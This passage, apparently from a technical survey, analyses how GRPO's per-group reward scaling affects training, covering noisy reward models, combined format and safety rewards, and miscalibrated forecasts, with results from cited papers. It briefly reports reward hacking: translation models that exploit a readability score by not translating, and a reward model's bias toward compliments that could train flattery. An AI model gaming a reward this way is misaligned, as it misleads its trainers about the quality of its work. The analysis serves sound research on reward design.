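Stratification leads to more searching even though it does not reward the policy for choosing better strata. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO lowers the probability of any stratum whose current average reward is low, even if it contains good strategies that the policy has not yet learned. A model that is bad at using a second search result may do worse with two searches than with one. Following the gradient of average reward then correctly makes a second search less likely, and the policy loses the practice that would have made a second search useful. Stratification removes this pressure while the skill develops. On this account, the method helps because it departs from the gradient of average reward early in training.

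The practical version also restores part of the missing term by blending the stratified advantage with the ordinary GRPO advantage. The stratified advantage has a weight of 0.6 for the Base model and 0.8 for the Instruct model. In the example with 20 answers, plain GRPO gives searching an average advantage of +0.30. The blend reduces this to +0.12 at a weight of 0.6 and +0.06 at 0.8, so the policy still moves toward searching, but more slowly.

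Blending matters most for rare behavior. If only one of eight answers uses two searches, it is alone in its stratum, so its stratified advantage is zero whatever its reward. If it is also the only correct answer, GRPO would give it an advantage of 2.65, and a blend with a weight of 0.6 on the stratified advantage would give it 1.06.

Zhu and colleagues introduced the blend to stabilize small strata, and it raised the Base model's average by 4.9 points over stratification alone. The improvement could equally come from restoring the reward for choosing better strata. Using larger groups would help separate the two explanations, because it would make small strata rarer without restoring that reward.

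## Small, noisy and combined reward differences

Scaling enlarges small reward differences, which is useful if those differences reflect quality. But learned graders make errors, and many runs add a small bonus for format or length to a larger reward for correctness, so a small difference often has little to do with what the trainer cares about most.

### When the grader's error exceeds the difference in quality

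Suppose response $i$ has reward $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is its true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is the grader's error, independent of the response. Within one prompt, quality has standard deviation $s$ and the error has standard deviation $\tau$, so the rewards have standard deviation $\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}$. Scaled advantages always have a variance of 1, and the error accounts for a fraction $\tau^2/(s^2+\tau^2)$ of it. The table uses $\tau=0.1$.

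| Spread of quality, $s$ | Error in centered reward | Error in scaled advantage | Error's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 96% |

Scaling multiplies a prompt's quality and error by the same factor, so it doesn't change the last column, but it does change how much the noisy prompts count. If a batch contains equal numbers of prompts from the first and last rows, error makes up 7% of the total variance of the centered rewards but 50% of the total variance of the scaled advantages.

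Error that is drawn independently for each response averages out over many steps. It also limits the distortion of the weights, because a prompt's implied weight in large groups becomes $1/\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}$. In the last row this is 9.8, compared with 50 for an error-free grader. A learned reward model, however, gives the same response the same score every time, so more samples will not remove its errors. If it slightly overrates answers that open with a compliment, then on a prompt where all answers are equally good, scaled training pushes toward compliments at full strength, while unscaled training pushes only in proportion to the small gap in scores.

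### Removing the scaling with a learned reward model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use the same model of quality plus noise to argue that scaling helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. Their method, DARLING, multiplies each response's quality score by a measure of how much its meaning differs from the other responses in its group. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight responses per group and a learned reward model to score quality. Each cell below gives the result with scaling, then without.

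| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only (GRPO) | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × new wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × new meaning (DARLING) | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

The last column counts answers with different meanings on a benchmark of open-ended prompts, where the original model scored 5.28. Removing the scaling improved eight of the nine results, and the one decline, of 0.9 points, was well within its margin of error. The largest change was in DARLING's diversity. Plain GRPO's diversity stayed far below the original model's with or without scaling.

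With 0/1 rewards for competition mathematics, the scaling made almost no difference. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 23.4% with it and 23.5% without it when given one attempt per problem, and about 53.4% either way when given 128. Li and colleagues attribute this to the absence of noise. But in a group of eight with mixed 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so scaling can change the relative size of two groups' advantages by a factor of at most 1.5. The standard deviation of reward-model scores has no such lower limit, so scaling can distort the groups' relative weights much more, even if the scores are free of error.

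A graded reward without noise would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not test one or measure its reward model's error. The chat runs also had a small KL penalty, while the mathematics runs had none, and removing the division changes the penalty's strength relative to the reward. The results are good evidence against scaling reward-model scores in this setup, but weaker evidence that noise is the reason.

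### A lower bound on the noise

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, study agents that act over several turns and derive a lower bound on the noise in a scaled update. Let $g$ be the expected update for a prompt and $\hat g$ its estimate from $G$ responses, scaled by the true standard deviation. In the notation above,

$$\mathbb E\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac1G\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{s^2+\tau^2}\;\mathbb E\lVert\nabla\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2 .$$

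The grader's error adds $\varepsilon_i/\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}$ to each advantage. This term averages to zero for every response, so it is uncorrelated with the rest of the update and its variance adds to the update's total variance.

Wang and colleagues treat $s^2+\tau^2$ as a single quantity, the reward variance, and describe the noise as growing in inverse proportion to it. But the reward variance includes the error, so it can't fall below $\tau^2$, and the fraction $\tau^2/(s^2+\tau^2)$ can't exceed 1. In the table, the fraction rises from 4% to 96%, a factor of 25. Without scaling, $\tau^2$ replaces the fraction and is the same in all three rows.

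They also bound the ratio of signal to noise by $\sqrt G\,\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}/\tau$. This is always at least $\sqrt G$, so it cannot show that any prompt is too noisy to learn from. Their proof yields a tighter bound once we use the fact that independent error adds nothing to the expected update:

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2}}\;\le\;\sqrt G\,\frac{s}{\tau}.$$

For $s=0.02$, $\tau=0.1$ and groups of eight, the bound is 0.57, so the noise in a single update is larger than the signal. Making them equal would take at least 25 responses, with or without scaling.

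If scaling amplifies noise from prompts with little reward variance, dropping those prompts should help GRPO more than Dr. GRPO. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a filter that keeps the highest-variance prompts until they account for 90% of the batch's total variance. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the filter raised GRPO's success rate from 12.1% to 21.1% and left Dr. GRPO's at about 12%. Averaged over four tasks, the gains were 2.4 points for GRPO and 0.8 for Dr. GRPO (the paper's summary gives 3.7 for GRPO, which does not match its four results). But on FrozenLake, a navigation game with 0/1 rewards, the filter lowered GRPO's score by 3 points. Without the filter, Dr. GRPO reached only 23% on that game, against GRPO's 71%, so removing the scaling does not help on every task. The filter also changes the training objective, because the groups it drops would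 otherwise have contributed to the updates.

Another of their experiments shows that reward variance doesn't always indicate a useful signal. They made the moves in FrozenLake increasingly random. The filter helped when up to half of the moves were random, but its advantage disappeared at 80% and above, where luck causes much of the difference in reward between attempts.

### A small bonus that counts as much as a wrong answer

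Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and proper formatting earns another 0.1. All eight answers to a prompt are correct, and one lacks the formatting. The rewards are seven times 1.1 and once 1.0, with a mean of 1.0875 and a standard deviation of 0.033. The unformatted answer's advantage is

$$\frac{1.0-1.0875}{0.0331}\approx-2.65 .$$

If instead all eight answers are well formatted and one is wrong, the wrong answer's advantage is also −2.65. Scaling has made a fault worth 0.1 points as serious as one worth a full point. (Libraries that compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator give −2.47 in both cases.)

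The same formatting fault lowers an answer's advantage much less when correctness also varies within the group. Suppose two of the eight answers are wrong but formatted, five are correct and formatted, and one is correct but unformatted. The standard deviation is then 0.43, and the advantages are −1.73, +0.61 and +0.38, respectively. Missing the bonus lowers a correct answer's advantage by 0.23, about a thirteenth of the 3.02 in the group where every answer was correct.

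In general, with parts $r_k$ and designer's weights $w_k$, normalizing the sum gives

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k)}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}},\qquad \sigma_{\text{sum}}^2=\sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2+2\sum_{j<k}w_jw_k\operatorname{Cov}(r_j,r_k).$$

All parts of a combined reward share one divisor, so within a group a point of correctness still counts ten times as much as a bonus of 0.1, but the divisor changes between groups. When only one part varies within a group, its weight cancels, so a bonus of 0.1 has the same effect as a bonus of 10.

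In Big-Math, 43% of groups of eight answers would give no training signal if correctness were the only reward. Adding a format or length bonus creates a signal in some of these groups, but it trains the model only to earn the bonus, and does so at full strength. Wang and colleagues use rewards of this kind. In one of their tasks, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and a wrong expression earns 0.1 if it uses the right numbers. If seven of eight answers are malformed and one earns the 0.1, that answer's advantage is +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

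*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that the divisor can also shrink when parts of the reward offset each other. Suppose correctness and brevity are worth one point each, and in some group every correct answer is long and every wrong one is short. Every answer then gets one point from these two parts combined, so a difference of 0.02 in a third part would determine the entire update.

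### Normalizing each part before adding

Two methods avoid the shared divisor. MO-GRPO, which Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MO-GRPO*, normalizes each part within the group and adds the results:

$$A_i^{\text{MO}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, do the same but allow a weight $w_k$ on each normalized part. They then normalize once more over the whole batch:

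$$A_i^{\text{sum}}=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{A_i^{\text{sum}}-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A^{\text{sum}})}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A^{\text{sum}})+\epsilon}.$$

GDPO's batch normalization keeps advantages from growing as the designer adds reward components, but it does not undo the weighting of prompts. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single reward, GDPO multiplies every GRPO advantage in a batch by $\sqrt{B/M}$, where $B$ is the number of groups in the batch and $M$ is the number whose responses have rewards that differ.

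Ichihara and colleagues measure a part's influence by its correlation with the advantage. For uncorrelated parts in large groups, this correlation is $\sigma_k/\sigma_{\text{sum}}$ under GRPO and $1/\sqrt K$ under MO-GRPO. Two parts with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 under GRPO, but 0.71 each under MO-GRPO. Dr. GRPO has the same correlations as GRPO, since dividing a group's rewards by a constant doesn't change them. The part with the larger standard deviation dominates because of the units the designer chose for the rewards, and normalizing the sum neither causes nor removes this dominance.

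Normalizing each part of the reward separately fixes the format example only if the designer also expresses the size of the bonus as a weight. Without weights, the unformatted answer among eight correct ones still gets an advantage of −2.65. With a weight of 0.1 applied after normalization, it gets −0.26 before the batch step, and missing the bonus lowers an answer's advantage by 0.30 in both of the example's groups, regardless of correctness.

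There is also a theoretical advantage. The sum of two 0/1 parts can take three values, so normalizing it generally follows no fixed objective. Normalizing each part separately does. In large groups, and before GDPO's batch step, the update climbs the average over prompts of

$$\sum_k w_k\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that a response earns part $k$.

Liu and colleagues give a different reason. With two responses and two 0/1 parts, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the better response leads by one point or two. GDPO doubles the advantages when the lead is two points, but so does GRPO without the division. For larger groups, Liu and colleagues count the distinct advantage values each method can produce, and GDPO produces the most. That is partly because GDPO can give different advantages to responses with equal totals, which is not necessarily an improvement.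 When three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one part and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, GDPO's advantages are zero, like GRPO's, because its two normalized parts cancel. This contradicts their claim that GDPO recovers a signal in this case.

### The lost exchange rate

A designer who makes correctness worth 1 point and formatting worth 0.1 is choosing how much of one to give up for the other. Normalizing the sum preserves this tradeoff within each prompt. Normalizing each part separately changes the weight of part $k$ to $w_k/\sigma_k$, its assigned weight divided by its standard deviation, so the tradeoff also depends on how much each part varies.

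Suppose a policy gives only two kinds of answer to a prompt: correct but unformatted answers, which earn 1 point, and wrong but formatted answers, which earn 0.1. If correctness and formatting are normalized separately and weighted equally, they cancel exactly and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the wrong answers alone also earn a 0.1 bonus for brevity, the two bonuses together outweigh correctness, and training makes the wrong answers more likely even though they earn 0.2 points and the correct ones earn 1. With large groups, normalizing the summed reward cannot reverse a single prompt's update in this way.

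When the parts of a combined reward are normalized separately, a part that rarely varies gains the most weight. If the policy answers correctly half the time, breaks a safety rule in 1% of responses, and the designer weights both parts equally, then in large groups, reducing violations by one percentage point counts 5 times as much as raising correctness by one point. In groups of eight, it counts 1.4 times as much. When one response in a group of eight breaks the rule, it gets −2.65 from the safety part, and the other seven get +0.38 each. A designer may welcome extra weight on rare violations, but a part that penalizes a rare, harmless quirk of style would gain the same extra weight.

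*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training agents for caregiving, notes that a response with a safety violation can still get a positive total under GDPO, despite this amplification. In its setup, with five reward parts and groups of ten, the only response in a group with a safety violation gets −3 for safety. If it succeeds on the other four parts, and half the group succeeds on each of them, it gets +1 for each. Its total is then +1, so training makes the violating response more likely.

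The exchange rate between reward parts matters less if the designer sets a target for how often a rule may be broken instead of a fixed penalty for breaking it. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, automatically raise the weight on a rule while violations exceed a chosen rate and lower it otherwise. Normalizing the summed reward interferes with this, because changing one weight changes the shared divisor and so the influence of every other part. In a group where only violations vary, raising the weight has no effect. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalize each part before summing, and report more stable training in a grid world where the agent had to keep two kinds of violation to 1%. They acknowledge that this does not preserve the original objective, but the automatic weights can compensate for a wrong exchange rate as long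 as the targets are met.

### Experiments with separate normalization

Ichihara and colleagues trained translation models on two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. A language model that judged overall quality preferred MO-GRPO's translations to those of GRPO and Dr. GRPO in all five combinations of model and language. The largest gaps arose because some models learned to exploit the readability score by not translating. Llama-3.2-3B produced the following results when translating into Chinese, before and after the researchers added a penalty for output in another language:

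| | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in Chinese, original reward | 68.7% | 70.7% | 5.6% |
| Win rate over the untrained model | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |
| Not in Chinese, with penalty | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Win rate over the untrained model | 71.5% | 69.6% | 74.0% |

Repairing the reward closed most of the gap. GRPO had succeeded in raising the original sum. In the Japanese version of the task, it raised Llama's summed score to 1.50, compared with 1.35 for MO-GRPO, by training the model to write in English. Dividing each part of the reward by a constant standard deviation, measured in advance on older data, also prevented this exploit and did nearly as well as MO-GRPO. Constants also keep the relative weights of the parts fixed. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a reasonable reward scale matters more than normalizing in every group, though they warn that constants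 from one kind of text may not suit another.

In a simulated test, three graders scored 50 options on nearly the same underlying value, with noise of 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO, which normalizes each part of the reward separately, found good options faster than the other methods. It did so because a large standard deviation indicated an unreliable grader in this test, which will not always be the case.

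Liu and colleagues trained small models to call software tools, using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct are averages over five runs.

| | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third row shows a risk in simply dropping the division. Formatting was worth at most one point, compared with six for correctness, and the unscaled runs never learned it. Under GRPO, groups whose answers tied on correctness would have scaled up the formatting differences, so the amplification that seems harmful in the format example may have helped here. The paper does not test this explanation, or whether a larger format reward would have let the unscaled runs learn the format.

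On mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens, GDPO scored 2.3 to 6.3 points higher than GRPO on AIME for all three models, with fewer overlong answers. Models trained with either method scored below the untrained models, which mostly did not keep to the limit. On programming tasks with two rewards, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher. With three rewards, the pass rates were about equal, and GDPO's programs had fewer bugs. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of per-part normalization, because GDPO also adds the batch step, without which some of its runs failed to converge.

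Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit on AIME, under either method. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length goal being easier than correctness. Under GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation may also contribute, because the weight cancels in any group where only length varies. If one answer among 16 is too long, its advantage is −3.87 whether the weight is 1 or 0.25. However, these runs used dynamic sampling, which may have discarded such groups.

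Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better than lowering its weight. Accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO, while the share of overlong answers rose to 12% and 29%, respectively. Under this rule, a group of wrong answers provides no learning signal, so the policy is no longer rewarded for giving up quickly. In a group of correct answers, length is still the only part of the reward that varies, and a single overlong answer gets the full penalty.

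## Predictions of uncertain events: when scaling changes the right answer

In large groups, scaling does not change which answer to a prompt is best, as long as the divisor settles at one value for that prompt. The divisor does not settle when the reward depends on a chance event that all the responses in a group share. This happens when a model forecasts the result of, for example, an election or a laboratory experiment, and the trainer scores the forecasts once the result is known. Scaling can then teach the model to answer 99% when the true probability is 70%.

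### Scoring forecasts against a single outcome

Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Let $q$ be its true probability and $\hat q$ the probability that the model reports. A *scoring rule* $S(\hat q,y)$ turns the forecast and the outcome into a reward. The rule is *proper* if reporting $\hat q=q$ earns the highest expected reward, and *strictly proper* if every other report earns less. Two common strictly proper rules are

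$$S_{\log}=y\log\hat q+(1-y)\log(1-\hat q),\qquad S_{\text{Brier}}=-(y-\hat q)^2 .$$

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The Brier score is a squared error, negated here so that higher is better. Its expected value is $-q(1-\hat q)^2-(1-q)\hat q^2$, which has slope $2(q-\hat q)$ in $\hat q$ and therefore peaks when the forecast $\hat q$ equals the true probability $q$.

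Let $q$ be how often the event happens among questions that the policy cannot distinguish. The training data does not include $q$, only a single outcome for each question. The trainer samples a group of forecasts for a question and scores all of them against that outcome.

Suppose that the true probability is 70% and a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 90%. Under the Brier score, the 90% forecast leads by 0.08 if the event happens, and the 70% forecast leads by 0.32 if it does not. The 70% forecast scores better on average, because $0.3\times0.32=0.096$ is more than $0.7\times0.08=0.056$. Centering preserves these margins. In a group of two, scaling makes the margins equal, so only which forecast wins matters. The 90% forecast wins 70% of the time, so training moves the policy toward it and, by the same argument, from 90% toward 99%.

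### The target of scaled training

For large groups, we can work out exactly which forecast scaling favors. Let $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores that the policy's forecasts receive if the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ the same quantities if it does not. A forecast's advantage is $(S(\hat q,1)-\mu_1)/\sigma_1$ in the first case and $(S(\hat q,0)-\mu_0)/\sigma_0$ in the second. Its average over the two outcomes is

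$$\frac{q}{\sigma_1}\big(S(\hat q,1)-\mu_1\big)+\frac{1-q}{\sigma_0}\big(S(\hat q,0)-\mu_0\big).$$

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived this expression. The two means do not depend on the forecast in question, so they don't affect which forecast is best. Dividing the remaining weights by their sum turns them into probabilities:

$$\tilde q=\frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1+(1-q)/\sigma_0}.$$

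Up to a positive factor and a constant, the average advantage is now the expected score if the event had probability $\tilde q$. Since the scoring rule is strictly proper, the best report is then $\tilde q$. Scaled training therefore steers the policy toward giving each outcome a probability proportional to its true probability divided by the standard deviation of scores under that outcome.

If an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.2 when it happens and 0.5 when it doesn't, the two weights are $0.7/0.2=3.5$ and $0.3/0.5=0.6$. The target is then $3.5/4.1$, or about 85%. More training data would not correct this, because the error is in the expected update.

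Questions that resolve "yes" and those that resolve "no" act as two strata with shares $q$ and $1-q$. Scaling reweights them as it reweights prompts, but the best answers in the two strata are 100% and 0%, so any change in the weights changes the best compromise. If the policy already leans toward "yes", its scores vary more after a "no", so scaling shrinks the updates from the outcome it predicted was less likely.

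Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, give another argument, which doesn't need large groups. If every score is multiplied by ten when the event happens and left alone otherwise, the best report for an event with a 70% chance becomes $7/7.3$, or about 96%. But scaling within each group cancels the factor of ten, so the advantages are the same under the original rule, which rewards honesty, and the new one, which rewards exaggeration.

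### Why the target keeps moving

The standard deviations depend on the policy's current forecasts. Suppose these cluster tightly around some value $c$. Small differences between forecasts then translate into differences in score through the slope of the scoring rule at $c$. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, state a general result about these slopes. For any differentiable proper rule, the slope if the event happens and the slope if it does not have sizes in the ratio $(1-c):c$. For the Brier score they are $2(1-c)$ and $2c$, and for the log score $1/c$ and $1/(1-c)$. So $\sigma_0/\sigma_1\approx c/(1-c)$, and the formula for the target becomes

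$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q}\approx\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The target's odds are the true odds multiplied by the policy's current odds. For an event with a true probability of 70%, this gives the following targets.

| Forecasts cluster near | $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ | Target of scaled training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.43 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 70% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 84% |
| 90% | 9 | 95% |
| 99% | 99 | 99.6% |

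A policy that reaches the correct forecast of 70% does not stay there, because its target is then 84%. When it reaches 84%, the target is 93%. The target is above the current forecast in every row because the true odds are greater than 1. If the event's true probability is below 50%, the target is always below the current forecast, and the policy drifts toward 0%. The drift disappears only when the true probability is exactly 50%.

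The size of the push is even simpler. Consider a forecast that lies slightly above the group's average, by $\delta$, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the forecasts. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the slope of the scoring rule, so the forecast's advantage is $+\delta/s$ if the event happens and $-\delta/s$ if it does not. The average is

$$(2q-1)\,\frac{\delta}{s}.$$

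This expression contains neither the scoring rule nor the current forecast $c$, and it holds for groups of any size. The linear reward $1-|y-\hat q|$ would give the same direction. That rule is not proper, because its expected value is linear in $\hat q$ and is highest at 0 or 1.

The argument applies to policies whose forecasts have little spread. When Bereket and Leskovec computed advantages for a policy that reports every percentage equally often, scaled and unscaled estimates both came close to the true values. The two standard deviations are equal for this policy, by symmetry. A run can therefore begin well and go wrong only later, as its forecasts converge on a value other than 50%. The small constant in the denominator eventually limits the drift, but a constant of one millionth does so only once the forecasts are almost identical.

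Scaling also erases differences among proper scoring rules that can matter in practice. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved news questions with five such rules. They centered rewards without scaling them, to preserve each rule's incentives. The average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies was 0.110 before training. After training, it was 0.043 with the log score, 0.057 with the Brier score and 0.095 with a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50%. They did not test scaling, but for a policy with tightly clustered forecasts, it would have replaced all five rules with the same linear reward.

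### Experiments with yes-or-no events

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on synthetic data, where they knew the true probabilities. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, drew a success rate for each category uniformly between 0 and 1, and drew each answer at its category's rate. In place of a language model, they used a table of parameters to choose one of 99 tokens, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. The reward was the log score.

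With GRPO, the forecasts drifted to the lowest available token for every category with a true rate below one half and to the highest for every category above it, as expected under the linear reward. Without scaling, the forecasts matched the true rates.

The second experiment used data from a large set of CRISPR experiments, in which biologists reduced the activity of individual genes and recorded how cells responded. Qwen3-4B had to estimate, as a percentage from 1 to 99, the chance that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. Bereket and Leskovec balanced the data between strong and weak effects and tested the model on genes whose suppression it had not seen in training. They sampled four forecasts per question and trained the model for 16 passes through the data.

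The calibration measure sorts forecasts into ten bins and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the actual frequency in each. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Method | Synthetic: calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy | CRISPR: calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
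| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without scaling | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly changes because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, and forecasts drift to the correct side. A team that tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. Ranking gets worse because categories with true rates of 55% and 95% both end up with forecasts of 99%.

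The synthetic calibration error also matches the theory. A model that always answers 1% or 99% and is right 75.1% of the time has an error of $0.99-0.751=0.239$, exactly the measured value. For the CRISPR task, the same calculation gives 0.32, so the trained model was close to that extreme but had not reached it.

Clipping doesn't explain the result. In the synthetic experiment, GRPO's calibration error was 0.239 whether there was one update per batch or ten, and whether the clipping threshold was loose or very tight. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* supports this by proving that, for small enough steps, clipping does not affect which policies the expected update leaves unchanged.

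The CRISPR gap is probably larger than it would be in practice, where GRPO training could be stopped earlier. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the three other methods at the checkpoint with the best validation reward. They evaluated GRPO at the same step, even though its validation reward had begun to fall early in the run, because they wanted to see how its forecasts would develop.

Forecasts of real events show a similar pattern. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using a reward based on the Brier score and groups of four. Under GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without GRPO's scaling, the share was 7.9%. However, both runs used the same KL penalty coefficient. Differences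 in Brier score are usually well below 1, so the penalty was stronger relative to the unscaled reward, which may also have kept forecasts away from the extremes.

The unscaled run had a different problem. Some of its answers switched between English and Chinese or broke off mid-sentence. A larger unscaled run that penalized such text had a calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model.

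### More than two outcomes

Ye and colleagues extend the derivation to questions with $K$ possible outcomes, such as the winner of an election with several candidates. If outcome $k$ has probability $q_k$ and the policy's scores under that outcome have standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the target in large groups is

$$\tilde q_k=\frac{q_k/(\sigma_k+\varepsilon)}{\sum_j q_j/(\sigma_j+\varepsilon)},$$

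where $\varepsilon$ is the constant in the denominator. If every outcome is possible, the target equals the truth only when all the standard deviations are equal. A very large $\varepsilon$ also removes the distortion.

The distortion can make a forecast too confident, too cautious, or wrong about which outcome is most likely. Take three outcomes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If their standard deviations are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the targets are 65%, 26% and 9%, which are sharper than the true probabilities. Reversing the order of the standard deviations gives targets of 29%, 35% and 35%, so the most likely outcome becomes the least likely. Ye and colleagues prove that the forecast gets sharper, or at least no flatter, whenever more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations. In other cases, it may flatten, or probability may move from one outcome to another. Even a yes-or-no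 forecast can temporarily have a target that is too cautious. In the table above, a policy near 30% has a target of 50% for a 70% event. Because the weights change with the policy, the formula in general gives the direction of the next update, not an objective for the whole run.

Their experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched a dated news archive before forecasting. They trained it in groups of 16, with and without scaling, using either the Brier score or the log score as the reward. The table gives results after 39 training steps, on 3,188 forecasts about events absent from the training data. When there are several possible outcomes, the Brier score adds the squared errors over all of them. It ranges from 0 to 2 here, and lower is better.

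| | Brier reward, scaled | Brier reward, unscaled | Log reward, scaled | Log reward, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −2.005 | −1.515 | −2.127 | −1.542 |
| Unusable forecasts | 121 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

Scaling made both scores worse, whichever one was the reward. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 in the main evaluation, so training with scaling seems to have made the model worse at forecasting.

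Unusable forecasts account for part of the gap in the first comparison. Each receives the worst possible score, 2, and the scaled run with the Brier reward produced 121 of them. Leaving out each run's unusable forecasts reduces the gap in Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.04. With the log reward, unusable forecasts were about equally rare in both runs, and the gap stays at 0.09 without them. Ye and colleagues also compared the runs only on forecasts that were usable in both, and scaling still made the forecasts significantly worse.

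On those matched forecasts, the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Most of the harm was to how well the stated probabilities matched actual frequencies, rather than to how well the forecasts separated likely outcomes from unlikely ones. The scaled models were also more confident, so the distortion in this experiment did take the form of overconfidence.

The derivation only approximates these runs. It assumes that all the forecasts in a group rest on the same evidence, but each attempt here ran its own searches. The log reward also treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Ye and colleagues point out that this floor makes the rule slightly improper, because reporting zero for a very unlikely outcome then carries no extra penalty. But the floor was the same with and without scaling, so it doesn't explain the gap between the runs.

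### Avoiding the shared outcome

Both studies compare scaling only with no scaling. Another possible remedy is to divide by a single standard deviation for the whole batch. In a batch of several hundred questions, one question's outcome would barely change this divisor, so dividing by it should leave the targets almost unchanged.

Another option is to score each response against its own separately drawn outcome. A large group would then contain both outcomes in their true proportions and have a single standard deviation $\sigma$. A forecast's average advantage would be its expected score minus a constant, divided by $\sigma$, so the honest report would again be best. A trainer can do this when the event is repeatable, for example in a simulator or by asking many people for the same judgment, but not for an election.

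Separate outcomes would not help in groups of two. In the earlier example with the Brier score, a 90% forecast scores −0.01 if its event happens and −0.81 if it does not, while a 70% forecast scores −0.09 or −0.49. The 90% forecast scores higher whenever its own event happens, which is 70% of the time, so scaling still favors it. Separate outcomes would also make the rewards noisier at any group size, because some forecasts would score better than others by luck alone.

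A trainer can also avoid random outcomes by scoring forecasts against an estimated probability. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, compared the two approaches using scaled GRPO and arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version rewarded the model for how close it came to the answer. Another treated the answer as a percentage, flipped one coin with that probability for each problem, and scored the model against 0 or 100. A third rewarded only the format. After 512 problems, the model gave the arithmetic answer about 75% of the time when rewarded for closeness and about 67% when rewarded only for format. With coin flips it averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs.

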